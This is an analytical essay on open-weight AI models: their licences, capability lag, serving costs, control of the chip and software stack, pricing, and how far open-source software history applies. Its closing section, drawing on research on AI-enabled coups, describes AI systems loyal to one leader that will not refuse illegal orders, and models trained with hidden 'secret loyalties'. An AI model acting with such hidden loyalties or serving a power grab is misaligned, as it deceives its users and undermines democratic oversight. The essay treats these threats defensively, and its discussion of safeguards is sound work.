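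Some licences also limit what users may do. According to the newsletter Roo, the licence for Moonshot's Kimi K3 has a threshold of $20 million a year for companies that resell access to the model. It therefore restricts Moonshot's competitors, much as the database makers tried to restrict Amazon. DeepSeek, by contrast, released its V4.1-Flash under the permissive MIT licence. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Tencent published a preview of its Hy4 model under the equally permissive Apache licence in August 2026 but released the November version under its own licence.

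### What the user still lacks

The GNU Project defines source code as the form of a program that developers prefer for making changes. Weights only partly meet that definition. Developers can make many changes by fine-tuning the weights, but if a model was trained on false medical advice, removing those documents and retraining it requires the original data and the code that prepared it.

Moonshot published a technical report along with the weights of Kimi K3. It also released parts of its infrastructure, including fast code for the chips and tools for running AI agents on a large scale, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes. These are valuable to another laboratory with thousands of chips but of little use to a hospital that wants a better model next year.

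Earlier models give a rough idea of how much computing a successor would need. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, that training would take about 4 million chip-hours, or 168 days on 1,000 chips, and cost $12 million. Kimi K3 uses more than three times as many parameters for each token, so training it on the same amount of text would cost about $39 million. Neither figure includes staff, failed experiments or data collection. Closed developers appear to use far more computing. Epoch estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took 11 times as many operations as K2.5 and xAI's Grok 4 took 86 times as many, though it labels both estimates speculative.

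Open developers may have saved money through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that if claims of widespread distillation are right, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". Distillation is getting harder. According to Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, a developer could once learn a lot from a closed model's complete answers, but the most valuable parts are now the practice environments and prompts used to train agents, which closed companies can easily hide.

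Users who cannot train a successor to an open-weight model depend on someone else to release one. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, modelled developers' choices with data from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers who release their models must be counting on longer-term gains. Developers can change their release plans. Meta offered its Muse Spark model only as a service in April 2026, then released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October. Alibaba has published many Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max closed.

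### How far open-weight models lag

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It is the same size as Kimi K3 but had much more post-training. In early December it was the most capable open-weight model, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was the most capable American one.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open models lag behind closed ones, using an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. For each open model, he counts back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The leading closed model at that point, Claude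 Fable 5.2, had scored 368. Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

The lag of open-weight models at release has varied without a clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Part of the lag can come from a delay in publishing the weights. For example, Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for nearly two weeks before anyone could download it.

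Epoch AI measures the gap between open and closed models on every day in a period, not only on release dates, and averages those gaps. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, up from three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Because test scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated its index many times on random samples of the test results and counted the open model as having caught up if it won in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, and the gap grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher.

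Both methods probably understate the lag, because they leave out models that closed companies have not released and rely largely on public tests, which developers can practise for. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's results show a similar contrast. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of programming agents, it scored 65.7 per cent, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2 and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. But it ranked only 13th on Agent Arena, which judges models by their performance in more than 17,500 real working sessions (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). It was still the highest-placed open model there.

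The gap also differs by task. In October 2026, Epoch found open models six to seven months behind in hacking and computer security, and about seven months behind in understanding photographs of half-assembled furniture. A lag of this size hardly matters to a company that uses a model to summarise letters, because last spring's best model was already good enough. It matters more for long, difficult jobs. Mozilla estimates that open and closed models can both handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, but open models reach the 8-to-12-hour range about four months after closed ones.

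### How much memory a model takes

A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory to run it at a useful speed. The minimum is

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

Developers often train models with each parameter stored in two bytes (16 bits). They can then round the parameters to half a byte (4 bits) each, usually with some loss of accuracy. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so storing them takes 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits.

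| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 1,506 GB | 377 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Domyn Edge | 3.9 billion | 7.9 GB | 2 GB |

Actual files are larger than the 4-bit figures, partly because they include extra numbers for undoing the rounding. The 4-bit version of GLM-5.3 takes 464 gigabytes. PyTorchKR's *GPU 한 장에 안 들어가는 GLM-5.3 753B 모델을 DGX Station 2대에 나눠* (2026) describes how Nvidia split the model between two of its DGX Station desktop machines because the main chip in each has only 252 gigabytes of fast memory.

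Kimi K3.1 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model. Its parameters are divided into many groups, or experts, and it uses only a few of them for each token, about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. This makes it much faster than a model that used all its parameters, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may require different experts.

The server also has to keep each conversation in memory. For K3.1 Pro this takes about 33 kilobytes a token, so a conversation of a million tokens, the longest it supports, needs about 35 gigabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has a little over 2 terabytes of fast memory. After loading 1.4 terabytes of weights, it would have room for about 20 such conversations at most. 中华网's *GPUStack Day 0 支持 Kimi-K3* (2026) reports a test of the equally large Kimi K3 on one of these servers. The server handled ten long requests at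 once but ran out of memory at one setting and had to retry.

If each B300 rents for $5 an hour, the server costs about $350,000 a year, whether or not anyone uses it. The cost of a token therefore depends mainly on how busy the machine is. Serving 16 requests at once, Nvidia's two-machine set-up for GLM-5.3 produced up to 608 tokens a second, or nearly 2.2 million an hour. At the same assumed price, its two chips cost $10 an hour, or $4.57 per million tokens. An office that kept them that busy only a tenth of the time would pay $45.70 per million. A host with thousands of customers can keep its chips busy day and night, so most organisations would pay less to rent access than to run the model themselves.

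Enthusiasts have found cheaper ways to run large models slowly. In January 2026 Alex Cheema ran Kimi K2.5 on two Mac Studio desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, according to Alpha Insights. The computers produced 24 tokens a second, fast enough for one person to read but too slow for a busy office. Kimi K3.1 Pro would not fit on them.

### A small model on a laptop

A laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits and still have room for other programs. A conversation of about 33,000 tokens would add 2 gigabytes. The longest conversation the model supports would add 17 gigabytes, which would nearly fill the laptop's memory.

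Speed depends on how quickly the laptop can read its memory, because it has to read every parameter the model uses for each token. If the laptop reads 270 gigabytes a second, a model with 13.5 gigabytes of weights can produce at most 20 tokens a second. Inkling 2 Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab, is almost as large but uses only about 5.4 billion parameters for each token, or 2.7 gigabytes at 4 bits. The same laptop could in theory produce 100 tokens a second with it.

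The owner of such a laptop can run a small model without a cloud company, an internet connection or anyone's permission, which makes small models the closest equivalent to running Apache on a spare PC. They are much less capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from at most a year earlier. That may be enough for a lawyer who wants to search confidential files, but probably not for a company that wants an agent to work alone for a day on a large program.

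### Who controls the layers beneath the weights

A large open model depends on several layers of software and hardware, and different organisations control them.

| Layer | Example | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone with a copy, within the licence |
| Programs for running models | vLLM, SGLang | Open-source projects |
| Framework for building models | PyTorch | A foundation within the Linux Foundation |
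| Software for the chips | CUDA | Nvidia |
| Chips | B300 | Nvidia designs them and TSMC makes them |
| Data centres | Amazon's cloud | Hyperscalers, specialist cloud companies and some large users |

PyTorch lets a programmer describe a model's calculations without writing separate instructions for each type of chip. Researchers at Facebook developed it and released it under a permissive licence. In 2022 the company, by then called Meta, transferred it to the PyTorch Foundation. Nvidia and its rivals AMD and Google all have seats on the foundation's board, so no single company can make PyTorch proprietary.

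When a PyTorch program multiplies two tables of numbers on an Nvidia chip, it uses CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Nvidia has developed CUDA since 2006 and gives it away, but it works only with Nvidia's hardware. AMD has an open-source counterpart called ROCm. A model written entirely in PyTorch can move to AMD's chips with few changes. Keeping it fast is harder, because engineers get the best performance from small programs written for one kind of chip.

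*vLLM 深度优化 Kimi K3 推理* (杨, 2026) describes work from October in which Nvidia's engineers, helped by AI agents, rewrote the steps Kimi K3 goes through for each token. They cut the number of separate programs in each layer from 23 to 13. In one comparison, this made the same chips 1.68 times as fast, which would reduce the cost of each token by about 40 per cent. Nvidia contributed the improvement to the open-source program vLLM, but the code is for Nvidia's chips, so AMD or Huawei would have to do similar work for its own. Open models are a complement to Nvidia's hardware in Spolsky's sense, so the company gains by making them better and cheaper to run.

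Huawei's chips are a partial alternative to Nvidia's. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, Huawei announced that the model would run on its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems through versions of vLLM and SGLang, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A Chinese company can therefore use the leading open model without American chips. Training is harder to move to Huawei's chips. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its V5 model on them, and doing so would be much stronger evidence that they can replace Nvidia's.

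Chinese laboratories still seem to want Nvidia's hardware. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips, which American rules bar from China. Stan (2026) notes in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* that Moonshot disputes the documents. Export rules also give the US government some influence over the supply of open models, since the strongest open models come from Chinese companies that complain that they lack computing power.

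### Who runs open models for customers

Most users of large open models pay a host to run them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to open models alongside closed ones. Independent hosts such as Fireworks and Together compete with them, often using chips they rent from larger cloud companies.

Customers who use an open-weight model can change hosts more easily than they can move an online shop from Amazon's cloud to Google's. Each host can offer the same weights, and many accept requests in the same format, so a programmer may only have to change a web address, a password and the model's name. Hosts can still differ in quality. For example, one may round the weights more than another to save memory, which can make the answers worse. Moonshot publishes a tool for testing whether other companies run its models properly. A customer who also keeps a database and a fine-tuned model with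 one cloud provider will find it harder to leave.

Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects the leading closed developers to become an oligopoly like today's cloud market, while revenue from open models spreads across many more companies. Competition between hosts makes that spread plausible. But most hosts buy or rent Nvidia's chips, so a large part of what their customers pay goes to Nvidia.

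### Prices and use

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied why people pay for closed models when cheaper open ones are available. They combined data on models' prices, performance and use, with the usage data coming from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers send requests to many companies' models through one account. Nagle, who had earlier helped to estimate Apache's value, also advises the Linux Foundation (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), so he has a professional connection to open-source software.

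Nagle and Yue found that open models reached about 90 per cent of closed models' performance on release and soon narrowed the gap, and that running them cost 87 per cent less. Yet closed models processed nearly 80 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens, MIT Sloan reports. Nagle and Yue calculated that if users of each closed model that had a better and cheaper open rival switched to that rival, average prices would fall by more than 70 per cent. Extending this calculation to the whole market implied savings of $24.8 billion in 2025.

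The savings figure is probably too high. It relies on test scores as a full measure of quality, although open models do worse on secret tests than on public ones. It also depends on the assumption that OpenRouter's users resemble companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Nagle and Yue suggest that switching costs, brand loyalty or poor information may explain why people stay with closed models. Technical switching costs are a weak explanation on OpenRouter, where changing models is easy, though a careful company would still have to test the new model on its own work.

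Open models have since become much more popular on OpenRouter. By mid-2026 they accounted for 69.1 per cent of the tokens that could be classed as open or closed, according to *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz. Their share of spending is smaller, at about 23 per cent if open tokens still cost 87 per cent less. At illustrative prices of $1 per closed token and 13 cents per open token, 100 tokens would cost $39.88, of which $8.98 would go to open models. OpenRouter also attracts programmers who like to compare models, and its figures exclude use of ChatGPT and direct purchases from closed developers.

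The price advantage is smaller among the most capable models. Mozilla calculated in September 2026 that the best open model cost 60 per cent as much as the closed leader and scored three points lower on Artificial Analysis's main index. That 40 per cent discount is less than half the 87 per cent that Nagle and Yue found across a wider range of models. One likely reason is that the best open models have grown so large that they are expensive to run.

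Evidence that open releases force closed companies to cut prices is mostly circumstantial. The clearest case is from China, where DeepSeek released its V2 model with open weights in May 2024 and sold access very cheaply. Within weeks, Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97 per cent and Baidu made two of its models free. The timing suggests that DeepSeek helped start the price war, although ByteDance also undercut its rivals that month with a closed model.

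In other cases, it is harder to separate the effect of competition from that of falling costs. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80 per cent in June 2025, five months after DeepSeek-R1 appeared, but said it had found more efficient ways to run the model. Interconnects describes enormous cost reductions once a permissively licensed open model can do a task, while many people keep paying for the best closed model because it can do things open models cannot yet do. On this account, open models hold down the price of abilities that are a few months old, but closed developers can still charge more for the newest ones.

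## Whether the software record applies to AI

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, predicted in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that AI would develop as Linux had. He wrote that Linux first attracted Unix customers because it was cheaper and they could change it, and that it later became more advanced because so many companies were working on it. He published the essay alongside the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B and expected Meta's models to lead the industry from the following year.

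He also gave a business reason. Meta's main income does not come from selling access to models, so it could give one away without losing that income. It also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's model the way it had depended on Apple's rules for iPhone apps. DEC had paid for the X Window System for much the same reason.

### What Meta has done since 2024

Meta did not take the lead in 2025. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers, and a former executive denied claims that the company had trained on test questions, according to Fortune (2026). Meta then spent $14.3 billion on a 49 per cent stake in Scale AI, a data company, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Wang's division released its first model,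 Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept the weights private. In *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Ars Technica called this a clean break with Llama.

In August Zuckerberg argued for openness again. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report his warning that everyone else would be worse off if a few companies, institutions or governments controlled the most advanced AI. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for personal computers, under the permissive Apache licence. It also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed product only five days earlier, as Patience (2026) points out in *Meta Reopens Its Models*.

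Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, followed in October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two Mac Studio desktop computers. Its licence has "limited commercial terms", so it grants less freedom than Glimmer's.

Meta probably had several motives for releasing the models. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta wanted to strengthen its case for government support and regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Google was also behind its main rival when it gave away Kubernetes. Patience sees the releases as a way for Meta to get its models onto hardware it does not control. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open AI was important, but told Chan and Ortutay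 that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems.

By late 2026, no open model had overtaken the closed leaders as Linux had overtaken Unix. A contributor to *Case-in-Point*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, had already questioned the comparison because he thought open AI had no project like Linux to lead it. He also compared Meta's use of the term "open source" to Microsoft's Shared Source programme, which mainly let people look at code without changing it. The objection is fair, because Linux could survive any one company's loss of interest, whereas nobody outside Meta could produce the next Llama when Meta changed its plans. According to Chatham House, the French company Mistral started as an open-source laboratory in 2023 but withheld its largest model the next year.

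### Complementary assets in AI

In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), the economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj draw a less hopeful comparison by applying Teece's theory of complementary assets to AI. They first ask whether developers can stop others from imitating their models. Patents offer little protection, partly because Google's researchers published the basic design of modern language models in 2017. Developers can keep their weights and training methods secret, but engineers take knowledge with them when they change jobs, so Azoulay and colleagues doubt that secrecy will keep competitors out for long.

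They expected control of six complementary assets to matter more:

- computing power for training
- systems for running models for customers
- safety procedures
- benchmarks
- large amounts of non-public training data
- information from users, whose corrections improve a model and so attract more users

If a few large companies held these, newcomers would mostly build applications on other companies' models, much as app developers build on Apple's and Google's phone systems.

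A leak gave the economists some evidence of what open weights change. In early 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Developers quickly trained the model to follow instructions and shrank it to run on cheaper machines. By the end of that year, 30 per cent of the language models introduced by start-ups and academic groups were based on Llama or its direct descendants. Yet people continued to adopt closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in large numbers. This suggests that access to weights helps outsiders experiment without necessarily weakening the leading companies. The evidence is imperfect because interest in AI was growing so fast that many of those projects might have started anyway with another model.

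The prediction about newcomers now looks too pessimistic. Moonshot and DeepSeek, both founded in 2023, trained some of the world's best models themselves. The argument about computing has held up better, since Chinese developers complain that they cannot get enough chips. Azoulay and colleagues also noted that Meta was buying 350,000 Nvidia chips, worth about $10 billion, to train its next models. Publishing the weights would not give anyone else control over how Meta used those chips.

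They thought the best hope for open AI might be a "rogue" technology giant that supported it for selfish reasons, and suggested Meta. They compared the possible result to Android, which made smartphones cheaper but brought few new companies into the market for phone operating systems. They warned that Meta might tighten its terms if openness stopped serving its interests, as Google had with Android. Meta tightened its terms within two years, although its later return to open weights shows that a company's interests can change back.

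### Two kinds of power over models

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that many people have misapplied ideas from open-source software to AI. They look at what goes into AI, including data, labour, programming frameworks and computing power. Open releases can let outsiders examine, reuse and build on a model, but the same few companies still own most of what is needed to develop and run AI on a large scale, so openness alone leaves power concentrated. They add that companies can use talk of openness to win favourable laws, and can profit when outsiders improve their tools.

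This argument describes ownership well, but it doesn't measure how much worse off users would be without open models. It also doesn't imply that openness is useless. The AI Now Institute, which West helps to lead, says that "meaningful openness" can challenge concentrated power as part of AI built for the public.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on who decides how a model may behave. The developer of a closed model makes that decision alone. If it tells the model to refuse questions about a banned political party, a newspaper that relies on the model has to accept the rule or find another supplier. With an open model, the newspaper can change the behaviour itself. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) makes a related political argument that AI laboratories are unelected and mainly serve their own and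 their shareholders' interests, so others should also have influence over the technology.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect open weights to increase competition among companies that build products on models. But they concede, citing Widder, that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration in chips and computing. The two papers therefore disagree less than they appear to. Someone who controls a model's behaviour may still have to rent the computers to run it from Amazon. Both papers rely mainly on reasoning rather than measurements, and Kapoor's co-authors included employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which had an interest in open models.

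More recent figures give each side some support. Tech Policy Press quotes Mozilla's estimate that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but about 4 per cent of the revenue. By that estimate, closed developers earn about 12 times as much for the same amount of work (96 ÷ 67 compared with 4 ÷ 33). Users of open models save money and have more freedom, but closed developers have far more revenue to spend on the next generation of models.

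### The cost of a new version

Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) argue that openness in AI raises problems beyond those of open-source software, partly because AI systems are too complex to be classed simply as open or closed. The differences between code and weights also affect how far the record of Linux, Android and the database forks applies to open-weight AI.

A new version of Linux reuses nearly all the code of the last one, and each contributor pays for only a small part of the work. When Redis changed its licence, its former contributors could launch Valkey eight days later. A new AI model, however, often needs a new training run. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing cost of Meta's Llama 2 models at about $6 million, for 3.3 million chip-hours at $1.80 each. The rough estimate for Kimi K3 was $39 million. The right to continue from the last open version is worth much less when few people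 can afford to do so.

Some new versions, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, are cheaper to develop because they rely on more post-training, and an outside company with enough skill and computing power could do similar work. Developers can also rent chips for a few months instead of building data centres. Training a strong model is therefore much harder than maintaining a fork of Redis but much easier than competing with Amazon's cloud. This helps explain why AI has attracted new companies while OpenStack's public clouds failed.

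Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, reduces the cost further. It has no close equivalent in software, since a customer who uses a closed database never sees its code. Zuckerberg defends the practice on the principle that people may learn from anything they can observe. Chan and Ortutay report that the Trump administration has promised to stop Chinese companies from using it to copy American models. If the administration succeeds, open models may fall further behind.

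### Whether many people can improve the same weights

A programmer who repairs a fault in Apache might change ten lines. The maintainers can read the change, test it and add it to the next version for everyone to use. Fine-tuning an AI model may change billions of numbers, none of which means much by itself. Nobody can review such a change by reading it, so maintainers can only test how the new model behaves.

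Combining improvements is also difficult. Suppose a hospital and a law firm each fine-tune the same model, and someone wants one model that is good at both jobs. One method is to add both sets of changes to the original:

merged weight = original + (hospital's − original) + (law firm's − original).

If a weight was 1.0 in the original, 1.3 in the hospital's model and 0.8 in the law firm's, the merged weight is 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, which neither organization wanted. Merging can work when the two sets of changes mostly affect different weights, but it can also produce a model that does both jobs worse. Kapoor and colleagues saw merging as a possible way for open models to gain some of the advantages of open-source software. So far, developers have mostly done the opposite, making many separate descendants from one model.

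Open developers also get less information from their users. A closed developer can see where its model fails and which answers people correct, but Moonshot cannot see what a company does with a downloaded copy of Kimi. This protects users' privacy but leaves the developer without data that could improve the next version.

The software around the weights develops much more like Linux. Programmers from competing companies work on PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang. Meta released Muse Spark Open with new code for SGLang that made individual calculations up to 3.95 times as fast, though the whole model ran only 3 per cent faster on one of AMD's chips. Other developers can read, test and improve that code. The record of open-source software is therefore a good guide to how these tools will develop, but not to how the weights will improve.

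### The cost of each use

Once a publisher had a machine running Apache, serving one more visitor cost almost nothing. Every answer from a large model, by contrast, uses expensive computing power. Free weights therefore remove a smaller share of the total cost than free server software did, which strengthens the companies that own chips.

Cheaper hardware could change this for individuals. At one byte per parameter, Muse Spark Open takes 816 gigabytes, which fits in the 1,024 gigabytes of two Mac Studios. The model uses 42 billion parameters for each token, and each machine can read 1.2 terabytes a second, so if the two work one after the other, they can produce at most about 29 tokens a second, which is enough for one person. A company with 1,000 busy employees would still need a host or its own servers.

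### Changing models, and how quickly they age

A programmer can usually switch models far more easily than an office can replace Windows. Open models therefore restrain prices more than Linux did on the desktop, because customers can quickly move to a better offer.

But easy switching doesn't favour open models in particular. Linux kept users partly because they had built their systems around it, and those users had reason to help maintain it. People can leave Kimi for a better closed model as easily as they arrived. Azoulay and colleagues also expected companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta to favour their own models in the browsers and messaging apps they control. A model that is the default on a billion phones may be hard to displace, even if developers can easily replace it in their own programs.

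Models also lose their advantage quickly, whereas a ten-year-old version of Apache can still serve web pages if someone patches its security flaws. A $10 million program that stays competitive for ten years costs about $83,000 a month, while a $10 million model that stays competitive for six months costs about $1.7 million a month, or 20 times as much.

The best protection that open licences offer is the right to keep using what has already been released, but it is weaker for AI models because they age quickly. When Red Hat ended CentOS Linux, users could keep an equivalent system going for years. If every open-weight developer stopped publishing next month, users would keep today's models, but these would soon be far behind newer ones on difficult work. The loss would be smaller for simple work.

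### What coding agents do to switching costs

AI is also changing the software markets that people compare it to. Coding agents can rewrite programs, and having to rewrite programs is one of the main reasons that leaving a supplier is expensive.

In February 2026 Cloudflare announced that one engineer, directing an AI model, had rebuilt most of Next.js in about a week for roughly $1,100 in model fees. Next.js is an open-source framework for building websites. Its developer, Vercel, also sells hosting, and competing hosts had struggled to support all the framework's features. Cloudflare's version, vinext, is meant to run the same websites on Cloudflare's network, so customers can leave Vercel with little rewriting. Vercel soon reported several security flaws in vinext.

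The same month, the web browser project Ladybird described using agents to translate part of its code from the programming language C++ to Rust. The work produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, and the project's founder, Andreas Kling, estimated that it would have taken him months by hand. He checked that the new code gave exactly the same output as the old.

Both projects had large sets of tests that the engineers and their agents could use to find errors. Many business systems have few tests, and some parts of a move between clouds are hard to test. An agent can rewrite a database query and compare its results with the original's, but it may lack information about which employees should be able to read customers' orders. Both projects are also successes that the companies and programmers chose to publicise, and neither involved moving a whole business from one cloud to another.

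Agents could shorten a move like the online shop's from Amazon to Google, which took 85 days of work, including 30 spent rewriting programs for a different database. If agents cut the rewriting to 5 days and the other work from 55 days to 45, the move would take 50 days, and at $800 a day its cost would fall from $68,000 to $40,000. Using an open-source database that both clouds offer would then save the shop only 5 days instead of 30. Agents may therefore make it less important to choose portable software in advance, because customers can rewrite their programs when they need to move.

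AI agents should also make forks easier to maintain, because they can do some of the work that users lack the programmers to do. But they also make it easier to imitate a program without using its code, as Amazon did with MongoDB, and they may weaken copyleft. In March 2026 a maintainer of chardet, a program that detects how a text file encodes its characters, used AI to rewrite it and changed its copyleft licence to a permissive one. The original author objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence.

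If software becomes cheap to copy and translate, owning data centres, data and customer relationships matters more. Customers may also come to depend on the company that supplies their coding agent. Open-weight models reduce that risk because customers can switch hosts.

### Economic power and the power to take over a government

A company with market power can overcharge its customers or refuse to serve them. An open model limits this even if it is somewhat worse than the best closed one, because many customers will accept lower quality at a low enough price, and those who choose badly can usually switch later. Political and military power are different because people cannot respond to a coup by switching to another government, and a restraint that arrives six months late may be useless.

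*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as developing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computers. Forethought, which published the report, thinks the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects.

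The report identifies three dangers, and open weights affect each differently:

| Danger | How it could help a coup | What open weights could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers loyal to one leader | They replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order. | Very little, because the leader can still use a loyal system. The leader could even fine-tune an open model for this purpose. |
| Secret loyalties | Someone trains a system to serve them while it appears to work normally for everyone else. | Let outsiders test the system, although a well-hidden loyalty may escape their tests. |
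| Exclusive access to powerful AI | The plotters can plan, persuade or attack in ways that nobody else can match. | Give others a substitute, if it is strong enough and they have machines to run it. |

### Would a weaker open model restrain the plotters?

The best argument for open-weight AI is that no single company can switch off every copy. If officials, journalists and courts rely on a closed model, its developer, or a group that takes over the company, could cut them off or alter the model's answers when they need it most. Neither could do this to copies of an open model that other people run on their own machines. Even a weaker model could help people examine official claims, find evidence of fraud or keep essential services running.

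The open model may make the plotters' task harder even if it is weaker than their own model. Suppose a power company's computers contain 100 security flaws. The open model can find 80 of them, while the plotters' private model can find 95, including the same 80. If the power company repairs everything the open model finds, the plotters have 15 flaws left instead of 95. They need more time and are more likely to fail or be caught. Defenders can also inspect their own systems freely, an advantage this example leaves out. Kapoor and colleagues relied on that advantage in 2024 when they judged that open models added little to the danger from automated searches for flaws.

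In the same example, the open model might still fail to stop the plotters, because a single unrepaired flaw could be enough. Open models lag further behind in computer security than in many other tasks, and a government or laboratory may have private models stronger than any on sale. Defenders also have to install their repairs before an attack. Researchers used an open model to build attacks from Firefox repairs, which suggests that the 2024 judgement may no longer hold.

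Computing power widens the gap. An eight-chip server can run about 20 very long conversations with Kimi K3.1 Pro at once, so a group with 100,000 servers could run 2 million, while a university with ten could run 200. Even if both had the same model, the group could investigate far more targets and plans at the same time. It could also improve its private model with its chips, order cloud companies to stop running open models for its opponents, and prevent new releases.

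Zuckerberg argued in a 2024 essay that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could restrain small groups of criminals because they had more computing power. He was writing about criminal misuse, but if he is right, a small institution with an open model will have trouble restraining a government or company with far more chips.

The argument for open models is strongest when plotters need months to gain power and depend on other people's ignorance or on their access to AI, and weakest when plotters can act within days, command an AI workforce that will not refuse orders and control most of the available computing power. In the second case, a copy of a model released months earlier would still help their opponents but would be unlikely to decide the outcome.

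Davidson and colleagues propose more direct protections, including that AI developers check their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several different parties. A legislature or court with access to the strongest model would not have to wait months for an open equivalent, though it would also need enough computing power that the plotters could not take away. They also propose that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Open weights could partly help with this, because a government could move the same model to another host if one refused service. But hosts running the same weights would not be independent suppliers of AI, since any secret loyalty trained into the model would be present at all of them.
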